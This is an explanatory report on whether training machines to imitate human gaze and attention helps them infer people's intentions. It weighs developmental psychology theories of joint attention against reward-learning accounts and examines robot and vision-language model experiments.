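# Whether imitating human attention helps machines infer human intentions

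## What it means to follow attention and to infer intention

People usually look at a thing before they use it, and they point at things they want somebody else to notice. From infancy on, people turn to see what someone else is looking at, and they often go on to guess what that person is trying to do. Engineers have tried to give machines the same advantage by building robots that track a person's eyes, assistants that receive a live record of where their user is looking, and AI models trained to favour the parts of a picture that people looked at. Psychologists have long argued over whether following gaze gives infants knowledge of what a person is trying to do or only the habit of looking in the right place, and the same question applies to machines.

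Suppose a woman walks into her kitchen and glances at the kettle. Someone sitting at the table might draw any of five conclusions:

1. Direction: she is looking towards the far end of the worktop.
2. Object: she is looking at the kettle, and not at the toaster behind it.
3. Goal: she is about to pick the kettle up.
4. Intention: she means to make tea.
5. Preference: she likes tea better than coffee in the afternoon.

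An observer can get the direction of her gaze from the angle of her head and eyes. Identifying the object, or gaze target, takes a little more information, because several things can lie along one line of sight. Geometry isn't enough to infer the goal, because the observer also has to know what people do with kettles. The intention depends on things that may be away from the kettle, such as the cup in her other hand or the guest in the hall. To infer the preference, the observer has to watch her on many afternoons.

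She may also have looked at the kettle with no goal at all, perhaps because it had just caught the sun. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes how strong contrast, colour and movement draw the eyes automatically. People told to look at one target sometimes look at a conspicuous distractor instead.

Correctly identifying where a person is looking and at what object might help a machine infer the person's goal, intention and preference, either immediately or with practice. Or those inferences might require separate knowledge about people that a machine can't get just by looking where they look.

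The difference between following attention and inferring intention matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. A household robot or software assistant acts for someone, so it must know what that person is trying to do. If a woman glances at the kettle to check that it is off before she leaves the house, a robot that switches it on has identified the right object but done the opposite of what she wanted, and a better eye tracker would not have prevented the mistake. If shared attention does bring understanding, developers can make progress fairly easily by collecting more gaze data and training on it. If it doesn't, the same effort could produce a machine that looks wherever its user looks and so seems to understand far more than it does.

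### Sharing attention, having a purpose

Gaze following means looking where another person looks. In *The eyes have it*, a review of social gaze in animals, Emery (2000) also counts head and body direction as gaze cues, since an observer can use them when the eyes are hidden or too far away.

Joint attention is more demanding because it requires two people to attend to the same thing and each to be aware that the other does. Two strangers reading the same departure board are not in joint attention, even if one looked up because the other did. In a passage reproduced in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello likewise say that two people's looking is simultaneous but not joint without this mutual knowledge. Some psychologists also require the two people to openly acknowledge that they are sharing attention, for example with a smile or a word.

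Researchers use the term "joint attention" differently. Emery applies it whenever one animal follows another's gaze to an object, and reserves "shared attention" for cases where both are aware of sharing it, which is what "joint attention" means in this report. *Developmental Trajectories and Sequential Analysis of Triadic Joint Attention* lists six names for similar phenomena and attributes the choice among them partly to theory. Researchers disagree over whether joint attention is mainly a capacity for social understanding or a process of association, so the choice of definition can partly decide the question before any experiment is run.

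Unlike a glance, pointing is normally meant to be seen. *Developmental Trajectories of Joint Attention and Behavioral Request in Infancy* distinguishes declarative pointing, which shares an interest, from imperative pointing, which makes a request. A baby might point at a toy and look back at his mother's face to share his interest in it, or point because he wants her to give it to him. So an observer can see exactly what someone is pointing at and still not know why. Pointing at the kettle might mean "look, it's leaking" or "pass me that".

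An observer can follow a look or a point without understanding that it is about anything. An observer with referential understanding treats the look or point as being about an object, and not merely as a signal of where something interesting will appear. These two kinds of observer are hard to tell apart because both turn their heads the same way.

"Goal" and "intention" are near-synonyms in ordinary speech, but the difference matters here. A goal is the immediate outcome of an act, such as grasping a cup, and an intention is the purpose or plan that the goal serves, such as drinking from it. *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System* (Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues, 2005) calls these the "what" and the "why" of an action. Film clips made for its brain-imaging study show that the same goal can serve different intentions. In the clips, a hand grasps a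 cup either on a table laid for tea or after tea is over. The same two kinds of grip appear equally often in both settings, so viewers could not infer the intention from the grip. All of them still understood that the cup was being picked up to drink in the first setting and to clear up in the second, which they must have inferred from what else was on the table. A machine that followed only the hand, or the eyes guiding it, could not have distinguished the two intentions.

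A preference is what a person wants across situations. It can conflict with what the person is doing now, as when someone who wants to be a non-smoker reaches for a cigarette.

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. The classic test is the false-belief task. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. While Sally is away, another doll moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. Younger children tend to name the box, where the marble is, but from about age four most name the basket, where Sally thinks it is.

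The false belief is there for a reason. As long as Sally's belief is true, a child can predict her behaviour just by knowing where the marble is, without a thought for what is in Sally's mind. Gaze following has the same weakness as a test. People mostly look at things that are worth looking at, so an infant or a machine that turns to follow will find something worthwhile whether or not it has any idea why the other person looked. (The task does test beliefs in particular, and a child may well recognise simple goals long before passing it.)

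### What a machine might imitate

"Imitating human attention" can describe three quite different engineering projects.

One task is to watch a person from outside and work out which direction they are looking in and what object they are looking at. *Towards learning through robotic interaction alone* (2016) describes roboticist Brian Scassellati's early humanoid robot, which followed gaze and pointing to a location but could not recognise the object there. Many current attempts use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

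Another approach is to give the machine the person's gaze as an input. In *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), the user wears glasses with one camera facing forward and two facing the eyes. Software draws a translucent red dot on each video frame where the wearer is looking, crops a small close-up around the dot, and passes the marked frame and the close-up to a language model that accepts images. The eye tracker provides the gaze direction, and the language model interprets it.

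Most camera glasses on sale have no eye tracker. *EgoGazeLite* (2026) offers a substitute, a small model that predicts the wearer's gaze from the video alone. The prediction can be good enough for choosing which part of the frame to keep, but it is an estimate of where a wearer would probably look in such a scene. It will miss an unusual look that leaves no trace in the video, and that look may be the one that reveals the wearer's intention.

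The third project is attention supervision: training a model so that its internal attention matches where people looked. Roboticists do this with vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models extended to output robot movements. For *GazeAct* (2026), researchers recorded where human operators looked on the robot's camera picture while they steered the robot by remote control, and turned the recordings into targets for the model's attention. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives the quantity that such training tries to make small:

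L_total = L_action + λ · D_KL(G ‖ S)

L_action measures how far the robot's movements are from the correct ones. G is the distribution of human gaze over the picture, and S is the distribution of the model's attention over the same picture. D_KL is a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, and it is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets how much the mismatch counts. In both projects the robot is trained with other people's gaze data but runs without any, so it cannot respond to a glance from the person it is working for.

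These projects need different evidence. A machine could locate gaze perfectly and infer nothing from it, and a robot could benefit a lot from attention supervision without being able to tell where anyone in the room is looking.

### Attention in a network and attention in a person

Attention supervision rests on a comparison between two things that share a name. In a neural network, attention is a way of weighting information. An image-captioning model, for instance, may divide a picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and turn each of the 196 patches into a list of numbers, a vector. Before it produces the next word of the caption it computes a score for every patch, and the score depends on the patch and on what the model has produced so far. It then rescales the scores so that they are all positive and add up to one. These are the attention weights. Finally it multiplies each patch's vector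 by its weight and adds up the results:

c = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₉₆v₁₉₆

The network uses the sum c in choosing the next word. If the patch with the kettle has a weight of 0.6, the kettle dominates the sum, and a patch with a weight of 0.001 hardly affects it. The weights result from training and aren't set by hand. Training adjusts the network until its captions are correct, using whatever weights help it do that.

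People see sharply only with the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina, so they move their eyes several times a second, and looking closely at one thing means not looking closely at another. The network does not have this constraint. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference. On a grid of 196 patches, participants' gaze was about as concentrated as if it had covered 18 to 26 patches, depending on the task. The four captioning models trained for the study spread their attention over the equivalent of 91 to 195 patches and processed the whole grid at once. The models whose maps agreed best with human gaze were also the most diffuse, so a model can score high on agreement while attending very differently from a person. Christian and colleagues suggest that a diffuse map may score well because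 it covers the places people glance at while exploring.

The resemblance is weaker still for self-attention, which weights the parts of an input against one another. Transformers, the design behind most current language and vision models, use this form of attention. Lindsay sees nothing in self-attention that obviously corresponds to the way a person's current task directs attention, and thinks its closest relative in psychology may be priming, the effect of one stimulus on how people process the next. Lindsay also warns that attention weights do not always explain why a model produced its output.

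Gaze recordings also miss covert attention, in which people attend to something at the edge of their vision without moving their eyes. Lindsay notes that this may be useful to a social species because eye movements reveal knowledge and intentions that are sometimes better kept secret.

When engineers train a network's attention weights to match human fixations, they change what information the network combines in its next step, but they don't add the reason the person looked there. A woman who means to make tea and a woman who is checking the kettle's switch can look at the same patch of an image. To find out whether the human data contributed anything, researchers need to repeat the same training with a control target in place of real gaze, such as a uniform, central, random or machine-predicted attention map. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) used such a control, tuning one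 copy of an image classifier on people's fixations and another on the same fixations shuffled among the wrong pictures.

### Three views and where they part

The access view is that sharing attention with people gives an observer an understanding of their intentions, or builds one over time. The cue view is that gaze following is a learned response to a useful cue and needs no understanding of minds. The inference view is that gaze is evidence, and an observer needs a model of how people act to infer intentions from it. An observer with such a model can do inverse planning, which means working out which goals would make the observed behaviour sensible.

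The three views are partly about different things. The cue view mainly concerns what gaze following requires, the access view concerns what it leads to, and the inference view concerns what else must be in place. Someone could therefore hold the cue view of young infants and the inference view of adults without contradiction. Emery comes close to a mixed position, allowing that gaze following in monkeys may be an automatic reflex while treating it as one ingredient of theory of mind, alongside experience and empathy.

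The access and cue views conflict in four places, and the oldest dispute is about infants. A baby who follows a look may take it to be about something, or she may have learned that turning that way tends to be rewarded. On the access view, this understanding of reference should appear early and contribute to gaze following, whereas the cue view holds that gaze following can occur without it.

Some people and animals might have one skill without the other. If joint attention builds an understanding of intentions, those who have little of it should also have trouble with intentions. A clear case of one skill without the other would count against the access view, at least in its strong form.

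A third disagreement is over whether a person's purpose can be identified from eye movements alone. If it could, a machine could manage with very little knowledge of people, but if the same eye movements fit many purposes, the machine has to rely mostly on its model of the person, as the inference view holds.

The last is about training. On the access view, a system that learns to attend where people attend should get better at judging what they are trying to do. On the cue view, it should get better only at finding the right place. On the inference view, any gain beyond that should depend on what the system already knows about how people act. Experiments can test these predictions by asking about purposes as well as locations, and by comparing real gaze with a control target, such as a map fixed on the middle of the picture. If the control produces the same improvement, the improvement did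 not come from human gaze.

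## The view that shared attention gives access to intentions

Psychologists developed the access view to explain how babies learn to understand other people, long before researchers trained robots on human eye movements. Two influential versions come from Michael Tomasello's group in Leipzig and from Simon Baron-Cohen in Cambridge. Both hold that sharing attention helps children understand minds, but they differ over what a child must already have for shared attention to help.

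### Understanding goals and wanting to share them

Tomasello and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, argue that joint attention requires both an understanding that people act in pursuit of goals and a motive to share feelings, goals and attention with others. They argue that the two develop together during a child's first fourteen months. They think great apes largely have this understanding too, but that the motive is unique to humans.

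Infants develop this understanding in steps. Six-month-olds already follow gaze, and they expect a person who has reached for an object to reach for it again. Tomasello and colleagues don't take this as evidence that they understand goals, because a baby could do it just by knowing what people usually do. They date an understanding of goals to about nine months, partly because of an experiment in which an adult repeatedly failed to hand over a toy. Sometimes he kept it to tease the infant, and sometimes he tried to hand it over but couldn't get it out of its container. Infants of nine months and older were more impatient when he was teasing, but six-month-olds weren't.

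By about fourteen months, infants also seem to grasp that people choose between ways of reaching a goal. In another experiment, an adult switched on a light by touching it with his head. Infants copied this more often if his hands had been free than if he had been holding a blanket around himself. They apparently assumed that if he could have used his hands, he must have had a reason not to.

Tomasello and colleagues treat attention as a choice of the same kind, since people attend to what is relevant to their goals. They cite a study in which an adult who had already played with two of three toys gestured vaguely towards all three, said how cool "it" was and asked for it. Infants of 12 and 18 months tended to give him the third toy, which was new to him. This is good evidence that they understood something about his attention. They had to rely on their memory of what he had seen before,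 because his gaze took in all three toys equally.

Babies show the motive to share most clearly when they point. A 12-month-old who points at something is satisfied when the adult looks back and forth between the baby and the object and says something nice about the object. The baby is not satisfied if the adult only looks at the object, or ignores it and smiles at the baby. Tomasello and colleagues conclude that the baby wanted to share attention for its own sake.

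Suppose a father and his daughter are building a tower of blocks, and he glances at a red block beside her knee. She can find the block just by following his gaze, but because she is building the tower with him, she can also work out that the block is for the tower and that she should pass it. On Tomasello and colleagues' account, this is roughly what joint attention adds to gaze following. She can use their shared goal to interpret his glance, and she can tell from the glance which part of the job he has reached.

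The girl understands the glance because she already knows what they are doing. So although this is a persuasive picture of how sharing attention helps people understand each other, it supports the access view less than it may seem to. In Tomasello and colleagues' account, an understanding of goals is one of the ingredients of joint attention, and joint attention then leads to more advanced abilities: language, collaboration and eventually an understanding of beliefs. They acknowledged in 2005 that almost no research had linked any particular social experience to how quickly individual children progress. Later studies have followed infants over time to look for such links.

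### Baron-Cohen's four mechanisms

Baron-Cohen gives gaze a more central role. His book *Mindblindness* (1995) divides the ability to read minds into four mechanisms, some of which provide input to the others. Scassellati's *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* describes each mechanism in turn for readers who might want to build it.

The intentionality detector responds to anything that moves by itself, whether the infant sees, hears or feels it. It interprets the movement as a sign of a want or a goal, as in "he wants the food", and needs no information about eyes to do so.

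The eye direction detector responds to anything that looks like a pair of eyes. It detects whether the eyes are directed at the infant or at something else, and it represents the result as seeing, as in "she sees me", rather than only as an angle. Baron-Cohen assumes that infants interpret gaze as a mental state from early on, which the cue view denies. But that state is only one of perception, and the detector does not represent what the person wants.

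The shared attention mechanism compares the two detectors' output about another person with what the infant is attending to, and represents them both as attending to the same thing. Scassellati's example is "John sees (I see the girl)". The mechanism also makes the output of the intentionality detector available to the eye direction detector, so that the infant can interpret a look as a sign of wanting. If gaze gives access to goals anywhere in the model, it is through this mechanism. For example, a baby who sees her father look at the biscuit tin can represent him as wanting a biscuit.

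The theory of mind mechanism handles the remaining mental states, including beliefs that may be false, such as "John thinks (Elvis is alive)". It also stores general knowledge about how mental states are connected. *Does the Study of Autism Justify Minimalist Innate Modularity?* (Baron-Cohen, 1998) describes a simple test of one such connection. A child hears that Sally touched a box and Anne looked inside it, and has to say which of them knows what is in the box. Typically developing three- and four-year-olds choose Anne and, if asked why, tend to say that she looked.

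In typical development, both detectors are working by nine months, although the eye direction detector has only its basic functions at that age. The shared attention mechanism develops between 9 and 18 months, and the theory of mind mechanism between 18 and 48 months.

Because the model specifies what passes between its parts, it also predicts what happens when one of them fails. An infant without a working intentionality detector could still tell what people see, but she could not connect where they look with what they want. If the eye direction detector failed, or received no input because the child was blind, the shared attention mechanism could still draw on the intentionality detector through hearing and touch. Shared attention is harder to establish without sight, but Baron-Cohen expects blind children to establish it.

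Failure of the shared attention mechanism should do the most damage. The child could register that her father is looking at something and that he wants something, but she couldn't connect the two. Her theory of mind mechanism wouldn't develop normally either, because it depends on input from shared attention. Baron-Cohen thinks this happens in some autistic children, while in others only the theory of mind mechanism is impaired. The model is unusually easy to test because it rules out a good understanding of beliefs in anyone who never developed shared attention. A few clear cases of this would be a serious problem for it.

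Baron-Cohen is less definite about how much of this is innate. His 1998 article contrasts his model with the psychologist Alan Leslie's proposal that infants are born with a dedicated mechanism for representing mental states. In his own model, the early mechanisms mostly steer attention. The eye direction detector draws the infant to people's eyes, which lets her learn what gaze reveals about their minds. He also discusses an even simpler theory, in which infants start with only a tendency to look at faces and learn about eyes because eyes move a lot. He cites patients who have lost the ability to reason about minds but kept other abilities, and others with the opposite pattern. He acknowledges that these cases suggest the ability is separate but don't show that it is innate.

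Later models still link shared attention to theory of mind. Stephenson et al. (2021) propose one that also includes reward, emotional evaluation, empathy and a sense of agency.

### Two claims under one name

People who say that gaze gives access to intentions may be making either a strong claim or a developmental one. The strong claim is that following someone's gaze already involves reading their intention. The developmental claim is that an observer gradually learns to read intentions from the experience of following gaze.

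Neither Tomasello nor Baron-Cohen holds the strong claim. In Tomasello's account, six-month-olds follow gaze without understanding goals, and Baron-Cohen's eye direction detector represents what people see but not what they want. Leslie's theory, as Scassellati describes it, comes closer. In it, a system for detecting goals emerges at around six months, and its most typical sign is attention to eye gaze, though attending to gaze need not itself be goal detection.

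The strong claim would be false if even one observer reliably followed gaze with no idea what anyone was trying to do. The developmental claim could still be true, because that observer might not have learned to read intentions yet. Refuting the developmental claim would require showing that gaze following makes no difference to how intention reading develops, or that people who never follow gaze learn to read intentions just as well and just as early.

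The developmental claim is also ambiguous in a way that matters a great deal for machines. A child might learn about intentions from shared attention, as she learns French from hearing it. Or shared attention might only trigger a mechanism that was going to develop anyway, in which case the content comes from the child rather than the experience. Baron-Cohen leaves this open, suggesting that the theory of mind mechanism is either a more mature form of the shared attention mechanism or something that shared attention triggers. If children do learn about intentions from shared attention, a machine might learn about them from gaze data. But if shared attention is only a trigger, a machine without the mechanism will learn nothing about intentions this way, however much gaze data it trains on.

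### The same idea in robotics

Scassellati hoped to build a robot with a theory of mind, following the psychologists' models. He thought such a robot could learn from people through ordinary social signals, as infants do, without its teachers needing special training. He started with the inputs to Baron-Cohen's two detectors. His humanoid robot, Cog, was to distinguish the motion of living things from that of objects, and to identify where people were looking. He did not promise that a robot built this way would have human abilities. He also found the connections between Baron-Cohen's mechanisms less well specified than a robot builder would like, including the one that is supposed to explain how people infer what someone wants from where they are looking.

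Recent work relies on training instead of the separate mechanisms. People's eyes move before their hands do. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* describes this as a sequence of scanning, planning and acting, and concludes that gaze encodes "intent, planning, and execution patterns". On this view, a robot that learns to attend to the same places should learn some of the planning as well as the movements.

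Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) add in *GazeVLA* that gaze should transfer from people to robots better than movement does, because their bodies differ. A robot's gripper can't copy the motion of a human hand exactly, but a robot and a person both putting fruit in a basket have reason to look at the same fruit. Gaze is thus a middle layer between the task and the movement. They say that their approach "moves beyond learning what humans do to understanding why they do it".

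This is the most ambitious form of the access view, and it depends heavily on the word "why." GazeVLA represents an intention as one point in the camera image, which in this report's terms is a gaze target, or at best a hint of the goal. The robot also receives its task as a written instruction, so it doesn't have to discover the purpose from gaze. Experiments can show whether the method helps robots, but a robot could get better at putting fruit in baskets without learning anything about why a person would want it there.

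### The argument step by step

Put together, the case for expecting a machine to learn intentions from human attention looks something like this:

1. People usually look at things that matter for what they are doing, often just before they act. Recordings of eye movements during known tasks bear on this, and they also show how often the same looks fit several different tasks.
2. An observer who follows a look takes it to be about its object. The main evidence comes from experiments on what infants expect to find when they follow someone's gaze.
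3. Sharing attention connects the look with a goal, so that the observer can tell what the person is trying to do. Infant experiments bear on this too, as do studies of autistic people and apes.
4. Repeated sharing of attention builds a general capacity to infer intentions. The relevant evidence is from studies that follow infants over months or years, and from blind children, who can't follow gaze at all.
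5. A machine trained to attend where people attend acquires whatever it is about shared attention that has this effect in children. The evidence here comes from experiments on AI models and robots.
6. Knowing what people intend in the moment leads to knowing what they want more generally. This depends on how well observers can infer preferences from behaviour across many situations.

The developmental claim depends on premise 4, but the strong claim does not. Premise 1 is the best supported and the one roboticists cite most, but it does little to favour the access view. Supporters of the cue view also accept it, because gaze would not be worth learning to follow if people looked at random.

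The psychologists' work supports premise 5 less than it supports the other premises. In Baron-Cohen's model, infants have an intentionality detector that works without information about gaze, and in Tomasello's account, they want to share what they are doing with other people. A network trained on a map of where people looked doesn't get the detector or the desire to share from that map.

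## The view that gaze following is a learned cue

The cue view undermines the second step of the argument because, on this view, a baby can follow a look without taking it to be about anything. Moore and Corkum (1994), in *Social understanding at the end of the first year of life*, proposed that infants learn to follow gaze by gradually discovering that a caregiver's gaze predicts where interesting things will be. Gaze predicts this because adults tend to look at other people and at whatever they are handling, both of which interest babies.

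### Learning from what turns up

In reinforcement learning, a learner adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it gets. One of the simplest rules for doing so is enough to show how gaze following could start:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value the baby has learned so far to place on looking where her mother has just turned. The reward r is 1 if the baby found something interesting the last time she looked there and 0 if she didn't. The learning rate α sets how far each new result moves V.

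Suppose the mother's head turns lead to something interesting 80% of the time, α is 0.1, and V starts at zero. At first the baby looks around at random. The first time she looks the same way as her mother, she sees the cat, and V rises to 0.1. After three more successful looks, V is 0.34. The fifth time, her mother is looking at a blank wall, so r is 0 and V falls to 0.31. V keeps rising, with setbacks, to an average of about 0.7 after 20 looks. It levels off around 0.8, where the gains from successful looks balance the losses from unsuccessful ones. If there are four other places to look, and the interesting thing is equally likely to be in any of them when her mother isn't looking at it, looking at each of those places is worth only 0.05. A baby who prefers the more valuable look will by now usually follow her mother's gaze.

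V reflects how often a turn of the head has led to something interesting. It doesn't represent what the mother sees or wants, so a swivelling desk lamp that pointed at interesting things 80% of the time would have the same value.

Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006), in *Gaze following*, describe how Corkum and Moore tested this by training eight-month-olds to follow an adult's gaze, showing them an interesting sight each time they followed it. Training infants to look the opposite way from the adult was harder, though under the rule above it should be just as easy, so Corkum and Moore concluded that simple learning wasn't enough. Triesch and colleagues reply that a moving head draws a baby's eyes along with it, and that some of the infants may already have been able to follow gaze. This is a reasonable defence, but it contradicts the example's assumption that babies start from zero.

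### A simulated infant

Triesch and colleagues built a computer simulation from what they call the Basic Set to test whether ordinary learning would be enough for gaze following. Their simulated infant likes looking at faces and other interesting things, can tell which way a head is pointing, gets tired of looking at the same thing, and learns from reward. Real infants have all these abilities by about three or four months. The simulated caregiver tends to look at things the infant will find interesting.

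The infant and the caregiver face each other, with ten places around them where an interesting object might be. Time passes in steps of about a quarter of a second. The object stays put for at least four steps and then has an even chance of moving at each step. When it moves, the caregiver looks at its new location 75% of the time and somewhere else the rest of the time. At each step the infant either keeps looking at the same thing or looks somewhere else, and it knows where the caregiver's head is pointing only while it is looking at her. Seeing her or the object is worth 1 and seeing an empty place is worth 0, but the reward fades as the infant keeps looking and recovers when it looks away.

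The learning rule has one extra term:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V′ is the value of what the infant does next, and γ, which is 0.8 here, weights that value. The model needs this term because following gaze takes two steps. The infant has to look at the caregiver before it can use the direction of her head, and the term passes some of the value of finding the object back to the look at her face.

The simulated infant first learned to keep looking back at the caregiver's face, and then slowly began to look where she was looking. When the caregiver looked at the object only 25% of the time, the infant hardly learned to follow her gaze. Without habituation, it still learned, but very slowly.

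Richardson and Thomas (2006), in *The benefits of computational modelling for the study of developmental disorders*, calculate that the whole process took the equivalent of about seven hours of interaction. Real babies have a harder job. Deák, Triesch and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to share*, point out that parents roll their eyes, stare at walls and look at things babies find dull. A baby also has to pick out the relevant head turn from a parent's almost continuous movement, whereas the simulated infant is given the caregiver's head position, with exactly one position for each place. Deák and colleagues regard simulations like this one only as "proofs of plausibility", and that seems right. The simulation shows that reward could produce gaze following without any understanding of minds, but not that it does so in infants.

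Triesch and colleagues also changed the rewards to try to reproduce what happens in autism. When looking at the caregiver had a value of −1, the infant spent 1% of its time looking at her, compared with 49% in the standard version, and hardly ever followed her gaze. But when it did look at her, it became more and more likely to look where she was looking. Triesch and colleagues compare this to a finding that autistic children can follow gaze when asked to, though they may rarely do it spontaneously. The parallel is suggestive but isn't strong evidence for the model, because Richardson and Thomas impaired gaze following just as easily with three other changes, chosen to imitate ADHD.

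Richardson and Thomas also make a more basic objection. Triesch and colleagues offer their model as an alternative to theories in which infants are born with a module for following gaze. But their simulated infant receives information only about the caregiver, its rewards and the time, and it can only move its eyes. Richardson and Thomas think this looks more like a realistic version of an innate module than an argument against one. They may well be right, but the cue view can accept the point, because a module that evolved to move the eyes wherever a head turns wouldn't need any idea of minds either.

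In the simulation, the infant never learned to follow the caregiver's gaze if the things she looked at had no value for it. A machine that learned this way would follow its user's gaze only to the extent that the user looked at things the machine found rewarding. A household robot rewarded for finding brightly coloured objects would have no reason to notice its owner's glance at a plain grey switch, even if the switch was what the owner cared about.

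### Nagai's robot

Roboticists have taught gaze following to physical robots too. The best known in this debate comes from Nagai, Asada and Hosoda (2006), in *Learning for joint attention helped by functional development*. Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, describe its training as a repeated sequence:

1. The robot points its camera at an experimenter's face.
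2. The experimenter holds up an object and shifts her gaze to it.
3. Software blurs the camera image to imitate an infant's poor eyesight, and a neural network converts the image of her face into a command to the joints of the robot's head and neck.
4. The robot turns its head.
5. If the object is now in the centre of the camera's view, the network stays as it is. If the object is off-centre or out of view, the software makes random changes to the network's connections.

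Over many rounds, the connections that produce wrong turns keep changing, and those that produce right turns tend to last. Nagai and colleagues also made the task harder as the robot improved. The experimenter judged its turns more strictly, and the images gradually became sharper. By the end, the robot could follow her gaze in images it had not seen in training.

In *How does an infant acquire the joint attention ability?*, Nagai, Hosoda and Asada (2004) describe a related robot that looked for interesting objects and evaluated its own success, so it didn't need someone to judge its turns. It sometimes learned a false pairing because it found an object that the person was not looking at, but the researchers expected these pairings to drop out as statistical outliers. The same effect helps the baby in the earlier example, since her mother's occasional stares at the wall don't stop V from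 rising.

The 2006 robot had no information about what the experimenter saw, wanted or meant to do. Its feedback depended only on where the object appeared in the camera's view. This refutes the strong claim that following a person's gaze already involves reading an intention, but not the developmental claim.

### Testing the robot's prediction on infants

The robot learned to follow gaze left and right before it learned to follow it up and down. The images of the experimenter's face varied more from side to side, which gave the network more to learn from. Silverstein and colleagues reasoned that if infants learn in a similar way, they should go through the same two stages. The researchers knew of no theory based on understanding intentions that made this prediction.

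Infants saw a photograph of a woman's face with four copies of the same object around it, one on each side, one above and one below. The woman looked straight ahead for one second and then at one of the objects for two seconds. Only her eyes moved. An eye tracker recorded how much of the infants' looking at the four objects was directed at the one the woman was looking at. Control trials tested whether infants could move their eyes up and down as easily as sideways. In these trials, infants saw a cross instead of a face, and then a single object appeared in one of the four positions.

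| Age | Infants | Woman looks left or right | Woman looks up or down | Control, left or right | Control, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 12 months | 40 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 18 months | 20 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Silverstein and colleagues conclude that the 12- and 18-month-olds followed gaze horizontally but not vertically, and that the six-month-olds did neither.

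They give the chance level as 0.5, which would make 0.34 a dismal score. This must be a slip, because an infant who looked at four objects at random would spend a quarter of the time on the right one. Their own statistics fit 0.25 as well. The horizontal scores of the 40 12-month-olds had a standard deviation of 0.15, so a test against 0.25 gives:

t = (0.34 − 0.25) / (0.15 / √40) ≈ 3.8

The published t value is 3.72, whereas a test against 0.5 would have given about −6.7, so the 12-month-olds did score above chance when the woman looked sideways. The six-month-olds' horizontal average is almost the same as the older infants', and their vertical average is much higher, but their published t values of 0.36 and −1.13 don't fit these averages at either chance level. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these results are poor evidence that six-month-olds can't follow gaze.

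The older infants' results could also reflect a preference for looking sideways. If infants ignored the woman's eyes but spent a third of their looking time on each of the left and right objects and a sixth on each of the other two, they would score 0.33 when she looked sideways and 0.17 when she looked up or down. The 12- and 18-month-olds scored almost exactly that. The control trials can't rule this out because they showed only one object at a time, so infants had nothing to choose between. Silverstein and colleagues mention a pilot study in which 12-month-olds followed the gaze in these pictures, but the averages in the main experiment don't show that infants did so. A better test would be whether infants looked at the left object longer when the woman looked left than when she looked right.

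Even if the older infants were following gaze, the experiment confirmed only part of the prediction. The 18-month-olds did no better than the 12-month-olds when the woman looked up or down, so Silverstein and colleagues did not observe the second stage. They suggest that infants may reach it later, at least when only the eyes move, but a lasting difficulty with vertical gaze would have produced the same results.

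Learning is not the only possible reason for a horizontal advantage. More of the white of the eye is visible when people look sideways, which might make these movements easier to see. Silverstein and colleagues reply that infants should then have done better when the woman looked up than when she looked down, because the white shows when people look up but not when they look down. The infants did worst when she looked up. This is a good reply to that explanation, but infants might find vertical gaze hard to read for some other reason. The order in which they master different directions may also be weak evidence of what they think a look means, since a child could know that people look at things and still misjudge where someone is looking.

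### Lean and rich explanations

Psychologists call an explanation of infant behaviour lean if it relies only on simple processes such as learning from reward, and rich if it credits the infant with some understanding of minds. Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for a lean explanation is usually compatible with a rich one. An infant who learned to follow gaze through reward may also understand intentions. So they claim only that infants don't need such an understanding to follow gaze, and they prefer the lean explanation because it is simpler.

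Supporters of the access view have to make a similar concession. Beier and Spelke (2012), in *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze*, say that gaze-following studies alone can't show that infants understand looks as directed at things.

Simplicity is a good reason not to credit infants with an understanding of minds just because they follow gaze, but it is a weaker reason to conclude that they have no such understanding, and it gets weaker as there are more behaviours to explain. Around 15 months, most infants point at interesting things and check whether an adult is looking too. In *Origins of shared attention in human infants*, Deák and Triesch give a rich interpretation, that the infant knows other people can't see everything, and a leaner one, that she enjoys social interaction and pointing prolongs it. They say that no evidence favours either. But a child who follows gaze,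 points, checks and brings people the things they are looking for would need a separate learned habit for each behaviour, and at some point it becomes simpler to assume that she knows people see and want things.

The builders of Nagai's robot know what went into it, so nobody has to rely on simplicity to decide what it understands. Its network connected pictures of a face to movements of the neck, and its training required nothing more. The concession about infants therefore doesn't apply to this robot, but it may apply to today's vision-language models, which learn from enormous numbers of texts and pictures about people and what they want. Knowing how such a model was trained isn't enough to tell whether it understands a look, so researchers have to test it, much as they test infants.

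### Why looking at the same thing is not enough

Kaplan and Hafner (2006), in *The challenges of joint attention*, argue that a robot that looks where a person looks has not achieved joint attention. They describe several ways two robots can look at the same thing without it. Both might turn towards a squeaking toy or happen to notice the same ball. One robot might follow the other's gaze because it has learned that this often leads to something interesting, while the second robot takes no notice of the first. In the most difficult case, both robots are looking at a toy rabbit and each has information that the other is looking too, but one wants to play with it and the other is only attracted by its colour. The paper doesn't count this as joint attention either, because the robots are attending to different aspects of the rabbit.

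They defined joint attention as "a coordinated and collaborative coupling between intentional agents" who each aim to attend to the same aspect of the world. To achieve it, a robot would have to detect what others are attending to, direct their attention, coordinate with them (for example by taking turns), and understand that they have goals and plans. They credited the models of Triesch's and Nagai's groups with progress on detecting attention. But in 2006 they knew of no robot that had achieved joint attention by this definition, and they thought roboticists had most neglected the understanding of intentions.

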